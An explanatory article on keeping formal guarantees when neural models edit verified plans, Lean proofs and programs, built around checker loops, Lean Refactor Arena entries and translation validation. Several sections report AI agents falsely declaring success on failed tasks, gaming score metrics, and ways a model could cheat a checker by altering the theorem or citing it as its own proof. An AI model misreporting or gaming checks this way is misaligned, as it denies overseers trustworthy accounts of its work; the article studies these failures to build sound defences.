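# Using neural models to improve verified plans, proofs and programs without losing their guarantees

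## What a guarantee covers and how an edit can break it

Planners, proof assistants and program verifiers are symbolic tools, which work by explicit logical rules and guarantee what they produce or approve. For example, a plan from a correct planner reaches its goal, and a theorem follows from the axioms if a proof assistant accepts its proof. Neural models, especially large language models, generate text or actions from patterns learned in training, so their output carries no such guarantee. But they are good at jobs that symbolic tools do slowly or not at all, such as finding a shorter plan or supplying the missing step of a failed proof. Researchers therefore let neural models work on what a symbolic tool has certified, and the difficulty is keeping the guarantee.

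The model is allowed to change an artefact *a*, which can be a plan, proof, program or action sequence. A specification φ formally states what the artefact must satisfy, and φ(*a*) holds. When the model proposes a changed version *g*(*a*), φ(*g*(*a*)) must hold too. A property that must survive every change, or hold at every step of execution, is called an invariant. For example, "the current plan is valid" is an invariant across edits, and "the lift never moves with its doors open" is an invariant of execution.

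Even if φ(*a*) is true, φ(*g*(*a*)) may be false. The practical course is to ensure that the guarantee does not depend on *g* being right, since proving that *g* preserves φ for every artefact it might receive would require a theorem about all the possible outputs of a very large network. The specification φ must still stay fixed, because a model that could rewrite it along with the artefact could always make the two agree.

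### Planners, proof assistants and program verifiers

A planner starts from a description of a planning problem, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain lists the actions, each with preconditions (facts that must be true beforehand) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false). A PDDL task adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

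A proof assistant such as Lean is a formal language for definitions, theorems and proofs, together with software that checks them. A small core program called the kernel makes the final check, which determines whether a proof is accepted. It checks the finished proof in the same way regardless of whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

A program verifier such as Dafny or Verus does a similar job for software. The programmer states a precondition *P* on the input and a postcondition *Q* on the result, and the verifier turns the claim that the program meets them into logical formulas for an automatic solver. Lean can express the same claim, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, write it for a program *C* as

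∀*x*, *P*(*x*) → *Q*(*x*, *C*(*x*)).

In the worked example, *C* takes a list of numbers. The precondition requires that exactly one number appear once and every other number appear twice. The postcondition requires that *C* return the number that appears once. The claim covers every list that meets the precondition, whatever its length.

### A lift with two passengers

A small planning task shows how an edit goes wrong. A lift stands at floor 0. Passenger A waits at floor 1, passenger B waits at floor 2, and both want to reach floor 3. Three kinds of action are available:

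- The lift moves from any floor to any other, which counts as one action however far it goes.
- A passenger boards, which requires the lift to be at the floor where that passenger is waiting. Afterwards the passenger is aboard and no longer waiting.
- A passenger leaves, which requires the passenger to be aboard and the lift to be at floor 3. Afterwards the passenger is served.

The goal is to serve both A and B. The description sets no limit on how many people the lift can hold. Suppose a planner has produced the plan in the left-hand column below, and a neural model proposes the other two as improvements.

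| Step | One passenger at a time | Both collected first | B's boarding dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move to 1 | move to 1 | move to 1 |
| 2 | A boards | A boards | A boards |
| 3 | move to 3 | move to 2 | move to 2 |
| 4 | A leaves | B boards | move to 3 |
| 5 | move to 2 | move to 3 | A leaves |
| 6 | B boards | A leaves | B leaves |
| 7 | move to 3 | B leaves | |
| 8 | B leaves | | |

Planning researchers check such plans with a validator. The best known is *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), originally built for a planning competition. It checks that every step can be executed and that the final state satisfies the goal. For the lift, it records where the lift is and who is waiting, aboard or served, and updates that record one action at a time.

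In the eight-action plan, the lift is at floor 1 when A boards and at floor 3 when A leaves. It returns to floor 2, where B is still waiting and can board, and then takes B to floor 3. Each action's preconditions hold when the validator reaches it, and the record ends with both passengers served, so the validator accepts the plan.

In the seven-action plan, A is already aboard when the lift stops at floor 2 for B. The lift then makes a single trip to floor 3, where both leave. The validator accepts again, and the edit has saved one action. (Seven is the minimum, by a counting argument for which a machine-checked proof exists.)

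The first five steps of the six-action plan are valid. At step 6, B leaves the lift, which requires B to be aboard, but B never entered it and is still recorded as waiting at floor 2. The validator rejects the plan, and VAL can report which action failed and which precondition was unmet.

The edit removed a line from the middle of the plan, but the failure appeared at the end. Checking only the actions near the change would have missed it, so the validator has to replay the whole plan. It also has to check that the plan reaches its goal, not just that each action can be executed. If the model had also deleted "B leaves", all five remaining actions would be executable, but the plan would still be wrong because B would never arrive.

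This sort of mistake is common outside toy examples. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tests four language models on problems that take 2 to 30 actions. The most frequent failure was an action whose preconditions did not hold.

### Checkers and what they rest on

Validators, program verifiers and proof kernels are all checkers, which are programs that decide whether an artefact meets its specification. A checker is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification, and complete if it accepts everything that does. The guarantee requires soundness but not completeness. An incomplete but sound checker preserves the guarantee but can reject valid improvements, and one that rejected every plan would be sound but useless. Program verifiers are often incomplete because the automatic solver can give up on a correct program.

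The terms "sound" and "complete" also apply to whatever generates the artefacts. A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that language models used as planners are neither. They dealt with the unsoundness by running every plan through VAL.

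Soundness also has to be justified. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) proves that a plan validator written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL accepts exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid, which makes it both sound and complete. The theorem does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files or the command-line program that passes them on and displays the verdict. Those belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), which presents a planner written in Lean, lists its trusted base as Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the planner's own PDDL parser, and the definitions that express the meaning of PDDL in Lean.

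Definitions are easy to overlook in such a list because they are not software that can crash. Howey and colleagues warned that a soundness proof is relative to its authors' formulation of the semantics, so two planners can each have such a proof and still disagree about a plan. The checker's inputs matter as much. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of methods for checking language models' reasoning, traced every failure it catalogued to the checker's inputs or position rather than its judgement. One verifier got all 42 test cases right but then received the wrong subproblems from the model it was supposed to check.

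How much of the trusted base to worry about depends on where the artefact came from. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives different ways to validate a proof depending on whether the reader wrote it, a trusted colleague wrote it, or someone is trying to trick the reader. A neural model trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted can find a loophole without malice, so the cautious choice is to check its proofs as if they came from someone trying to trick the reader.

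### Why the model's own assurance does not count

Asking the model whether its edit is correct cannot replace this machinery, because a model's skill at producing plans does not show that it can reliably check them. The models do produce plans well. Corrêa and colleagues set 360 newly generated planning tasks, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best of three conventional planners solved 234. On Miconic, the competition's lift domain, the model solved 36 of 45 tasks, while each planner solved all 45.

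*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses an early experiment on stacking blocks, from 2023, as its running example. GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans, accepting 54 of the 55 valid ones and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. One of these plans picked at random had a 55% chance of being valid, compared with 59% for one that GPT-4 had accepted.

Much newer models than GPT-4 show the same weakness. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated robot tasks to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. The agents did not see the scorer's verdict, so they had to decide for themselves when they were done. Claude Code declared success at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex at the end of 70.9%. The paper's figures imply that Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of all episodes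 and about 74% of those where it declared success, while Codex succeeded in about 72% and 78%, so a declaration was some evidence of success, but very little. In a follow-up analysis, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without observing the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

A fresh copy of a model does somewhat better as a judge. Bai and colleagues showed one the last camera images that the agent had already received, and it missed about 30% of Claude Code's false claims and 19% of Codex's. Judges did worse on transcripts of customer-service agents. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five judge models with several prompts, and even supplied the full task specification. No combination scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of real from false success. The judges took confident closing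 language as a sign that the work was done.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of a different family check them. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. A model that judged an answer correct when writing it tends to judge it correct again when checking it.

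Better judges will help decide which edits to try first, but they still will not supply the guarantee. If one in every hundred edits a judge accepts is bad, and the errors are independent, the chance that a hundred accepted edits in a row are all good is about 37%. The errors are also unlikely to be random. A system that searches for short plans will favour the six-action lift plan over the seven-action one because the shorter plan leaves out something necessary. A system that searches hard for improvements is therefore also searching for the judge's mistakes. Pereira and colleagues built their system on the premise that "the agent's own report of success is not evidence", so a separate program re-checks the files the agent leaves behind.

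### Where to put the check

The most direct way to enforce a guarantee is to check the result after the edit. The model can propose any edit, and the system keeps its incumbent (the best version so far that has passed) unless the new version passes the checker. In the lift example, the system would replace the eight-action plan with the seven-action plan and then reject the six-action one. This works regardless of how often the model errs, as Samani and Atkeson put it, though a worse model wastes more of the checker's time.

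That works when a program can settle the question from the artefact alone. No program can decide in general whether two pieces of software return the same result on every input. The model can instead supply a proof with its edit, and the kernel checks the proof. The model then does the hard part, finding the proof, without anyone having to trust the model. This approach also rejects correct edits that come without a proof.

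Another option is to restrict what the model may influence or write. A planner can build the plan itself and use the model only to suggest which possibilities to explore first. Since the planner applies an action only when its preconditions hold, bad suggestions can waste time or lead to a longer plan but cannot produce an invalid one. If the model writes the artefact, a mask can remove every continuation that would break a rule. In the lift example, a mask could forbid "B leaves" whenever B is not aboard. This mask would guarantee that each step can be executed, but not that the plan reaches its goal, because the model could still send the lift up and down forever.

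The last place is execution, where a robot or vehicle meets conditions that nobody could test in advance. A safety filter alters or replaces a proposed action that would violate a safety condition. A runtime monitor watches the system and hands control to a simpler fallback when a violation is close. According to Samani and Atkeson, the filter blocks only violations that its model of the system can predict, and the monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to work.

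### Proved, statistical and tested guarantees

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. A proved guarantee holds in every case that its assumptions cover. The theorems of Pereira and colleagues apply to all tasks in a planning domain that pass certain checks, whatever their size and whether or not the model saw them during development. The validator's replay of a single lift plan also gives a proved guarantee, although it looks like a test. In this kind of planning, each action has exactly one outcome and the initial state is known, so the replay covers the only way the plan can unfold.

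A program is different, because each run covers one input and there may be infinitely many others. Tests can therefore find errors but cannot show that none remain. VAL, for example, had checked several thousand plans at a single planning competition, yet Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it could confuse distinct facts. It apparently ran names together, so a fact about objects called OA and OB could be mistaken for one about O and AOB. They used this bug to build wrong plans that VAL accepted. The competition benchmarks had never exposed the bug, presumably because none of them used names that collided in this way.

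A statistical guarantee bounds how often something goes wrong. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that uses conformal prediction. A language model scores candidate next actions, and the designers set a threshold using example instructions whose correct actions they know. On a new instruction, the robot keeps every candidate above the threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks the user. The remaining candidates include the correct action with a probability that the user chooses in advance, say 95%. The method needs no checker, which is useful because no program can look up which of two bowls a person meant. At 95%, the guarantee allows one miss in twenty, averaged over instructions like the examples, and it no longer holds if the robot starts receiving different kinds of instructions.

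A guarantee can include a probability and still be proved rather than statistical. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) uses a model checker, a program that explores every state of a mathematical model, to calculate bounds for plans that a language model wrote. The probability describes chance events in the modelled world, and the bound is calculated from the model instead of estimated from samples. Like any proved result, the bound has a trusted base, which here includes the translation of the plans into the model checker's language and the rounding in its floating-point arithmetic.

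## Checking each edit and keeping the last version that passed

Checking each edit after the model has made it takes only a simple loop. The loop needs a valid artefact *b*₀ to start from, a fixed specification φ, a sound checker for φ, and a score *S* that measures whatever the system is trying to improve. It runs as follows:

1. Make *b*₀ the incumbent *b*.
2. Ask the model for a candidate *c*, showing it anything that might help, such as the incumbent, its score and the error messages from failed attempts.
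3. Run the checker on *c*. If the checker rejects it, return to step 2.
4. If *S*(*c*) > *S*(*b*), make *c* the incumbent. Otherwise keep *b*. Return to step 2.
5. When time or money runs out, stop and return the incumbent.

Every incumbent is valid, by induction on the number of candidates tried. The first incumbent, *b*₀, is valid by assumption. If the incumbent is valid after *n* candidates, it is also valid after the next one, because it either stays the same or is replaced by a candidate that the checker accepted, and a sound checker accepts only valid candidates. The incumbent's score never falls, so the final version scores at least as high as *b*₀.

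This argument depends on the checker but not on the model. If the model produced random text, the loop would almost certainly return the original artefact, *b*₀, which is safe but no better than before. If an error in the checker let it accept a bad proof, however, the argument would fail. The argument also doesn't guarantee any improvement, since the loop may return *b*₀ or stop well short of the best version.

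### Shortening Lean proofs

Lean proofs suit this loop well. The theorem statement is the full specification, so any proof of it that the kernel accepts can replace any other. A shortened program also needs a proof that it behaves like the original. Machine-written proofs can often be shortened a lot, because developers reward proof-writing models for correctness and not for brevity. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model's proof of a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The proof is 4,357 lines long, 16 times the length of the informal proof.

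Lean Refactor Arena, a competition at a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, created a benchmark for the task. It has 60 theorems, ten from each of six sources, each with a working proof and a list of Lean versions. Cheng (2026) reports in *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* that the original proofs range from 4 to 5,538 tokens, where a token is roughly one name, number or symbol. Entrants in the closed track could spend up to $3 per problem on hosted models. Those in the open track had to use models with public weights, on four A100 GPUs for 48 hours.

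The Arena does not score length alone, for reasons that Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) set out in *Lean Refactor*. Length predicts checking time poorly, because one short command can set off a long automatic search. Lean and its main library, Mathlib, also change almost weekly, and the changes often break existing proofs. The score therefore has three parts:

*L* = 100(1 − *t*/*t*₀), *H* = 100(1 − *h*/*h*₀), *C* = 100*k*/*m*, *S* = (*L* + *H* + *C*)/3.

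Here *t* is the new proof's length in tokens and *h* is the work of checking it, which Lean counts in units called heartbeats. *t*₀ and *h*₀ are the same measures for the original proof. The new proof passes on *k* of the *m* listed versions. A proof that fails on the main version scores zero.

Suppose the original proof has 200 tokens, takes 1,000 units of work to check and passes on both listed versions. The table shows scores for it and three possible replacements.

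| Proof | Tokens | Checking work | Versions passed | *L* | *H* | *C* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 1,000 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Shorter and cheaper | 80 | 400 | 2 of 2 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 73.3 |
| Shorter and cheaper, but fails on the older version | 80 | 400 | 1 of 2 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 56.7 |
| Very short but slow | 2 | 3,000 | 2 of 2 | 99 | −200 | 100 | −0.3 |

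The last proof is valid, but the loop rejects it because tripling the checking work lowers the score more than the shorter length raises it. The proof in the third row fails on a Lean version where the original worked, yet it scores 23 points higher than the original, so a loop that relied on the score alone would accept it.

*A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the competition that scored 79.25. The entry chose its final proofs by total score, and two of the 60 pass on only one of their two versions. If a property must survive every edit, it should be part of the check, because the loop can give up any property that only adds to the score.

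### The EPFL system

Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, added compatibility to the check. Their system, built at EPFL, took first place in the open track. It runs the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, without further training, inside Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. The model can read the source files, search for useful lemmas and test drafts, but a separate host program determines which draft becomes the incumbent.

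Before the search starts, the host records the theorem, the source code that precedes it and the required Lean versions, and measures the original proof. It then treats each candidate as follows:

- It confirms that the theorem statement is unchanged. Otherwise the model could prove an easier theorem.
- It checks the proof in the original context, and refuses if that context already defines the theorem. Otherwise the model could cite the theorem as its own proof.
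- It runs fresh Lean processes for the required versions.
- It replaces the incumbent only if the candidate passes on every required version and raises *S* by more than 0.02 points.

The host records the result of each check in a record the model cannot modify, and selects the final proof from that record. A false claim of success in the model's output doesn't affect the selection, because the record contains no passing check for that proof.

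Model search ran for 47 hours and 42 minutes and reached a mean score of 82.07 over the 60 problems. A deterministic cleanup then tried edits such as deleting unused facts and trimming lists of lemmas, under the same acceptance rule. It improved 28 proofs and raised the mean to 82.18. The final proofs passed all 127 required checks, one for each pairing of a proof with a Lean version.

The cleanup gained little because it came last. In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar mechanical optimiser directly on the original proofs of 15 practice problems, and it raised the mean from 33.33 to 43.68. On the final benchmark, mechanical optimisation added only 0.07 points after their model had worked on the proofs. The largest savings come from finding a different way to prove the theorem, which mechanical edits do not do.

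The score is guaranteed never to fall only if it is measured accurately. Token counts are exact, but heartbeat readings vary a little between runs. A lucky reading could let a worse candidate replace the incumbent, and enough of these replacements could leave the loop with a proof worse than the original. Requiring candidates to win by a margin, such as 0.02 points, reduces the risk. In its last stages, Cheng's system goes further by measuring the old and new proofs back to back and comparing the new proof's worse reading with the old proof's better one. This noise affects only the score, so the incumbent remains valid.

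### Training models with the checker

Before the Arena, researchers had trained models to shorten proofs, using Lean to provide the training signal. Gu and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model and 145,000 machine-written proofs, and trained the model in two ways.

In the first training method, expert iteration, the model writes four simplifications of each proof and Lean discards the invalid ones. If the shortest valid version is at most 80% as long as the original, the pair becomes a training example. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. In the second method, reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward equal to the fraction of the proof it removed, or nothing if its version is invalid or longer.

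On miniF2F, a set of competition problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning removed 63.6% of the average proof in a single attempt, compared with 49.0% for the model trained only by expert iteration. With the best of 32 attempts, the expert-iteration model did better, removing 72.3% compared with 70.9%, because reinforcement learning had made the attempts more alike. A loop that keeps the best of many attempts benefits from variety, and Gu and colleagues used the expert-iteration model in theirs.

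That loop draws 64 candidates from the current shortest proof, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from there. After six such rounds and two more with 1,024 candidates each, the average proof length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench, which uses problems from a university competition. The average reduction per proof was 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. These percentages are larger than the fall in average length because short proofs shrank by a larger fraction. The same method cut four Olympiad proofs by 44% to 54%.

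Gu and colleagues also tried having a second model repair failed candidates. It fixed 62% of them on miniF2F, but the repaired proofs were long. Even after automatic cleanup, fewer than 5% were shorter than the best proof already found, so making new attempts was a better use of effort.

Human-written proofs contain less that can be removed. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse rewrites and tested it on research libraries, taking the best of 16 attempts. Training raised the average saving from 0.12 to 0.33 tactics per theorem, where a tactic is one command in a Lean proof. The earlier ImProver (2025), an agent built on GPT-4o, saved slightly more, at 0.36. But ImProver 2 reduced the number of lemmas that a proof names by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.05 for ImProver.

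Training for that last goal made the model's rewrites riskier. The share of theorems for which it produced a valid proof fell from 75% to 46%, while the share whose proofs it improved rose from 4% to 11%. Without a checker, the added failures would outweigh the added improvements. Inside the loop, a failed rewrite wastes only the time spent on it, because the original proof stays in place.

### LeanPolish and the symbolic baseline

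Some of the shortening needs no neural model. LeanPolish (Bourigault, 2026, *LEANPOLISH*) is a symbolic program that tries a fixed list of short tactics wherever a tactic in the proof closes a goal. It also deletes unused facts and steps that do nothing. On 351 miniF2F proofs, one pass removed 19.7% of the tokens, and repeating it until nothing changed removed 27.5%. These percentages are not comparable with ProofOptimizer's because the proofs and the averaging method differ. On a subset of 99 proofs, the repeated passes did better than every combination of LeanPolish with a neural model that Bourigault tested.

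On 19 PutnamBench proofs, repeated symbolic passes alone removed 16.1% of the tokens, while alternating them with a trained neural editor removed 20.3%.

The benefit of training the editor is less clear. Bourigault recorded 33,402 accepted edits and 65,596 failed attempts and trained models on them. For local edits made after a single LeanPolish pass, the total reduction on PutnamBench was 9.3% with an untrained model given four worked examples and 9.0% with the trained one. Training did help when the model rewrote whole proofs, raising the reduction from 2.8% to 5.5%.

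A verified edit can still be a misleading training example. LeanPolish normally stops at the first tactic that works, so the successful tactic always comes last in its records. A model trained to pick the successful tactic scored 100% on 718 test cases, but so did a rule that always picked the last one tried. When Bourigault ran every tactic on the menu at each point and recorded every outcome, a newly trained model picked the best tactic 70.1% of the time, against 36.9% for the best untrained model. The goal to be proved now mattered, since hiding it lowered the trained model's score to 51.0%.

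LeanPolish makes many edits to one file, and edits that pass separately can fail together. For example, if a proof establishes the same fact twice, LeanPolish can remove either copy but not both. It therefore checks the complete edited file and drops some of the edits if the file fails. This check is necessary because the induction argument applies only if the checker has accepted the exact artefact that becomes the incumbent.

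### The cost in checker calls

Most candidates can be wrong without harming the result, but checking them all takes compute. Zhang and colleagues recorded 53,972 candidates, and only 15,032 were valid. ProofOptimizer's eight rounds used 2,432 candidates for each proof, and the Olympiad proofs took about 3,000 GPU-hours per problem.

The speed of the checker therefore limits how much the model can achieve. In the case Rao and colleagues timed, compiling a whole file from scratch took about four and a half minutes. At that rate, the 13,429 candidates in their closed-track run would have needed about 1,000 hours of compiling. Instead, they had Lean process everything above the theorem once and then check only the new proof each time, with a median of 5.7 seconds per check. The run still occupied 127 checking processes for over four hours, and the models cost $2.83 per problem.

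The fast check can make mistakes without breaking the guarantee, because at the end of the search a separate program compiles the winning proof in a fresh copy of the original file. If the proof doesn't compile, the program tries the next-best candidate, and so on down to the original proof.

The system can also save work by stopping a check once the candidate can no longer win. Suppose the incumbent is the 80-token proof in the table, with a score of 73.3, and the model proposes a 60-token proof, whose *L* is 70. Even if the new proof passes on every version, it needs an *H* above 50 to win, so its check must take fewer than 500 units of work. The system can therefore stop the check at 500. Rao and colleagues used such a limit, and it ended 5% of their checks.

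Their score rose with the number of candidates they could afford to check. When a cheaper service tier let them check 13,429 candidates instead of 7,335 for the same money, the mean rose by 1.03 points, to 87.99 on their own measurements and 87.88 on the Arena's. The returns diminish quickly. In Cheng's entry, which scored 86.31, the first stage produced about 91% of the improvement for 39% of the money. For some problems, checking more candidates may not help at all. One original proof was four tokens long, and none of the 301 candidates that Rao and colleagues tried improved on it.

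Giving the model advice helped less than giving it more attempts. Rao and colleagues saw no gain from lemma suggestions or longer prompts, and Cheng's models tried only 2.1% of the lemmas suggested in their prompts. Lu, Kong and colleagues had better results with a library of 9,237 refactoring strategies. Using this library with Gemini 3 Flash, an older model, shortened competition proofs by over 70% and beat ProofOptimizer on the same inputs. More capable models may need less advice, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

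### What the loop leaves unprotected

The loop ensures that each version it keeps passes the checker and scores at least as well as the last, but anything that neither the checker nor the score measures can get worse. Gu and colleagues found that some of their shortened proofs took much longer to check, usually because the model had replaced a fast argument with a brief command to try every case. When they scored proofs by heartbeats instead of length, the slow proofs disappeared from the miniF2F results, and the new proofs were slightly longer.

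Readability is harder to protect because nobody has a program that measures it. Shortening a proof sometimes makes it more readable. In Rao and colleagues' run, the model replaced a 1,754-token proof about families of overlapping sets with a 27-token proof that applies a more general theorem already in Mathlib. A mathematician would probably prefer the new proof. Other edits exploit how the Arena counts tokens. It counts `t.2.1`, which picks out part of a compound object, as one token, so replacing descriptive names with such expressions raises the score. Cheng's system also saved tokens by using the names that Lean generates automatically for hypotheses, which are uninformative to readers.

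Substitute measures also have gaps. Ahuja and colleagues count the lemmas that a proof names, on the theory that a proof with fewer names is easier to maintain. But an automatic tactic can use many lemmas without naming any, so switching to one counts as an improvement. They describe their measures as proxies and did not ask library maintainers which proofs they preferred. The measures can also conflict, since one rewards splitting a proof into independent parts, which often makes the proof longer. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes an agent that extracts fragments of machine-written proofs as separate theorems. A loop that scored only length could reject such changes.

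The check also can't cover future versions of Lean. Lu, Kong and colleagues found that their shortened miniF2F proofs worked on more of the later releases than the originals did. This test result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that a shortened proof will work on the next release.

Designers can add rules for what they care about, though doing so can lower the score. LeanPolish has a filter that stops it from replacing an explicit proof step with a general automatic tactic, because Bourigault considers the explicit step easier to maintain. The trained neural editor had no such rule. On a set of machine-written solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, 526 of its 753 accepted edits that used tactics from LeanPolish's menu violated the filter's rule, although all had passed Lean's check. Enforcing the filter reduced the total saving from 3.65% to 2.38%.

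## Rewriting a program together with a proof that it behaves the same

When a model shortens a Lean proof, the theorem statement defines what the new proof must establish. Most programs have no such statement, and writing one is hard. But an existing program already gives a result for every input, so it can serve as the specification for a faster version.

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, call this approach agentic verified optimisation. A coding agent receives a function *f* and has to deliver a faster function *f*′ with an equivalence proof, which establishes that

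∀*x*, *f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*).

Lean's kernel checks the proof that *f*′ equals the unchanged *f*. The agent tries to make *f*′ as fast as possible on a chosen workload while still passing this check, and it may change the algorithm, data structures or order of steps. A written specification can leave out behaviour that callers depend on, but equality with *f* covers everything that *f* returns. This includes bugs, so if *f* gives a wrong answer for an empty list, *f*′ must give the same wrong answer.

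### Translation validation and superoptimisation

Compiler developers faced this problem long before language models existed. An optimising compiler rewrites programs, and a mistake in one optimisation can silently change what a program does. Proving a whole compiler correct takes enormous effort, so in 1998 Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed translation validation, in which a separate tool checks the result of a single compilation. Necula applied the idea to an optimising compiler in 2000 by comparing programs before and after its optimisation passes (*ForTress*, 2026).

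The search comes from superoptimisers, which try many instruction sequences to find a faster one with the same effect. Ye and colleagues formulate their task in the same way as STOKE, a superoptimiser that used tests as a rough check during the search and validated the result afterwards. Superoptimisers handle short sequences in a fixed instruction set, whereas a coding agent can replace the whole algorithm.

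Alive2 is the leading translation validator for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. It checks that the new code refines the old code, which is a slightly weaker requirement than equality. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this weaker standard is used because some operations, such as dividing by zero, have no defined result, and compilers exploit that freedom. If the old code returns a well-defined value, the new code must return the same value and do nothing undefined, but if the old code divides by zero, the new code may do anything.

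Alive2 turns refinement into a logical formula and has an automatic solver look for an input that violates it. It unrolls loops only a fixed number of times, so it doesn't check later iterations. It can check a rewrite only for particular integer widths, such as 32 bits. The solver can also run out of time on claims that look obvious. If *x* and *y* are unsigned integers, dividing *x* by *y*, rounding down and multiplying by *y* cannot give more than *x*. Alive2 had not confirmed this for 32-bit integers after two hours.

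### What tests miss

Even with these limits, Alive2 finds errors that tests miss. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to vectorise 149 loops, that is, to rewrite them so that one instruction processes several numbers at once. For 125 loops, at least one of up to 100 attempts matched the original on random inputs. Alive2, with some added techniques, then proved 57 of these rewrites equivalent, refuted 37 and left 31 undecided, so at least 29.6% of the rewrites that passed the tests were wrong.

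Later papers quote the result as 38.2%, which is 57 of all 149 loops. The remaining 61.8% includes the refuted and undecided rewrites, as well as 24 loops for which GPT-4 never produced a rewrite that passed the tests.

In one refuted rewrite, the original loop reads the array `c` only when a number in another array is zero or negative, but GPT-4's version reads eight elements of `c` every time. The extra reads can trigger undefined behaviour that a test run may not reveal.

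Taneja and colleagues' 57 proofs assume that the arrays never overlap and that the loop's length divides evenly into vector-sized blocks, so the guarantee covers only callers that meet both conditions. The first assumption excludes a counterexample that Alive2 found, in which a loop sets `a[i] = b[i] + 1` and `b` starts one place before `a` in memory. Each step of the original loop then reads the number that the previous step has just written. A vectorised version reads eight numbers before it writes any, so it uses the old values and gives a different result.

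Tests are less reliable for GPU kernels, which are programs for graphics processors, unrelated to proof kernels. Benchmarks usually run such a program on a few random inputs of one size and accept it if the output is close to a reference. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that a program with an off-by-one error can pass at that size and fail at others.

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 machine-written GPU programs from a public collection, counting a program as accepted if the collection recorded a speedup for it. They found that 1,043 of these programs (39.5%) failed a check that involves no numerical tolerance. One had gained its fourfold speedup by returning the same piece of memory on every call, so a later call could overwrite an earlier result.

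Most of the 39.5% comes from one kind of failure. In 868 of the 1,043 failing programs, an input containing an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the marker for an invalid result) produced an ordinary number where the original would have passed the infinity or NaN on. Without the check for this failure, the failure rate is 8.7%. The programs' developers may never have meant to support such inputs, but each program was supposed to replace a specific existing one, and by that standard it failed. The difference can matter because a NaN is often the first sign that a training run has gone wrong.

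Shah and Shrestha also ran a standard benchmark test on the same programs, using five random inputs. Of the 2,472 programs that passed, 1,487 had failed at least one of the audit's checks. Tightening the tolerance only reduced the 1,487 to 1,263, because no tolerance can reveal errors on untested inputs.

A newer audit, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), examined six validators for such programs. Between 51.7% and 66.9% of the programs each validator accepted failed the audit, excluding those on which the audit could not reach a verdict. These rates are not comparable with Shah and Shrestha's, because the audit also penalised forbidden library calls and misleading timing, and its sample included programs constructed as controls.

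Adding a language model as judge does not close the gap. Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for T-LLM, which combines such a judge with a checker that explores executions up to a bound. A persuasive explanation is not enough either. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 whether an optimised loop for drawing the Mandelbrot set was equivalent to the original. All six answers were correct and the reasoning looked plausible, but a reader could not easily tell whether the steps formed a proof for the whole program.

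### From Alive2 to Lean proofs

A system can use Alive2 as the checker and return the original code whenever Alive2 does not confirm a rewrite. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this and also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with Alive2's verdict as part of the reward. The share of functions for which the model wrote new, verifiably correct code rose from under 20% to 90%. Its output ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for the handwritten LLVM pass it learned from. The model beat that pass in 20% of cases, so running both and keeping the faster result would do better than either alone. In a similar system, *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), the model did not outperform the conventional optimiser it was approximating.

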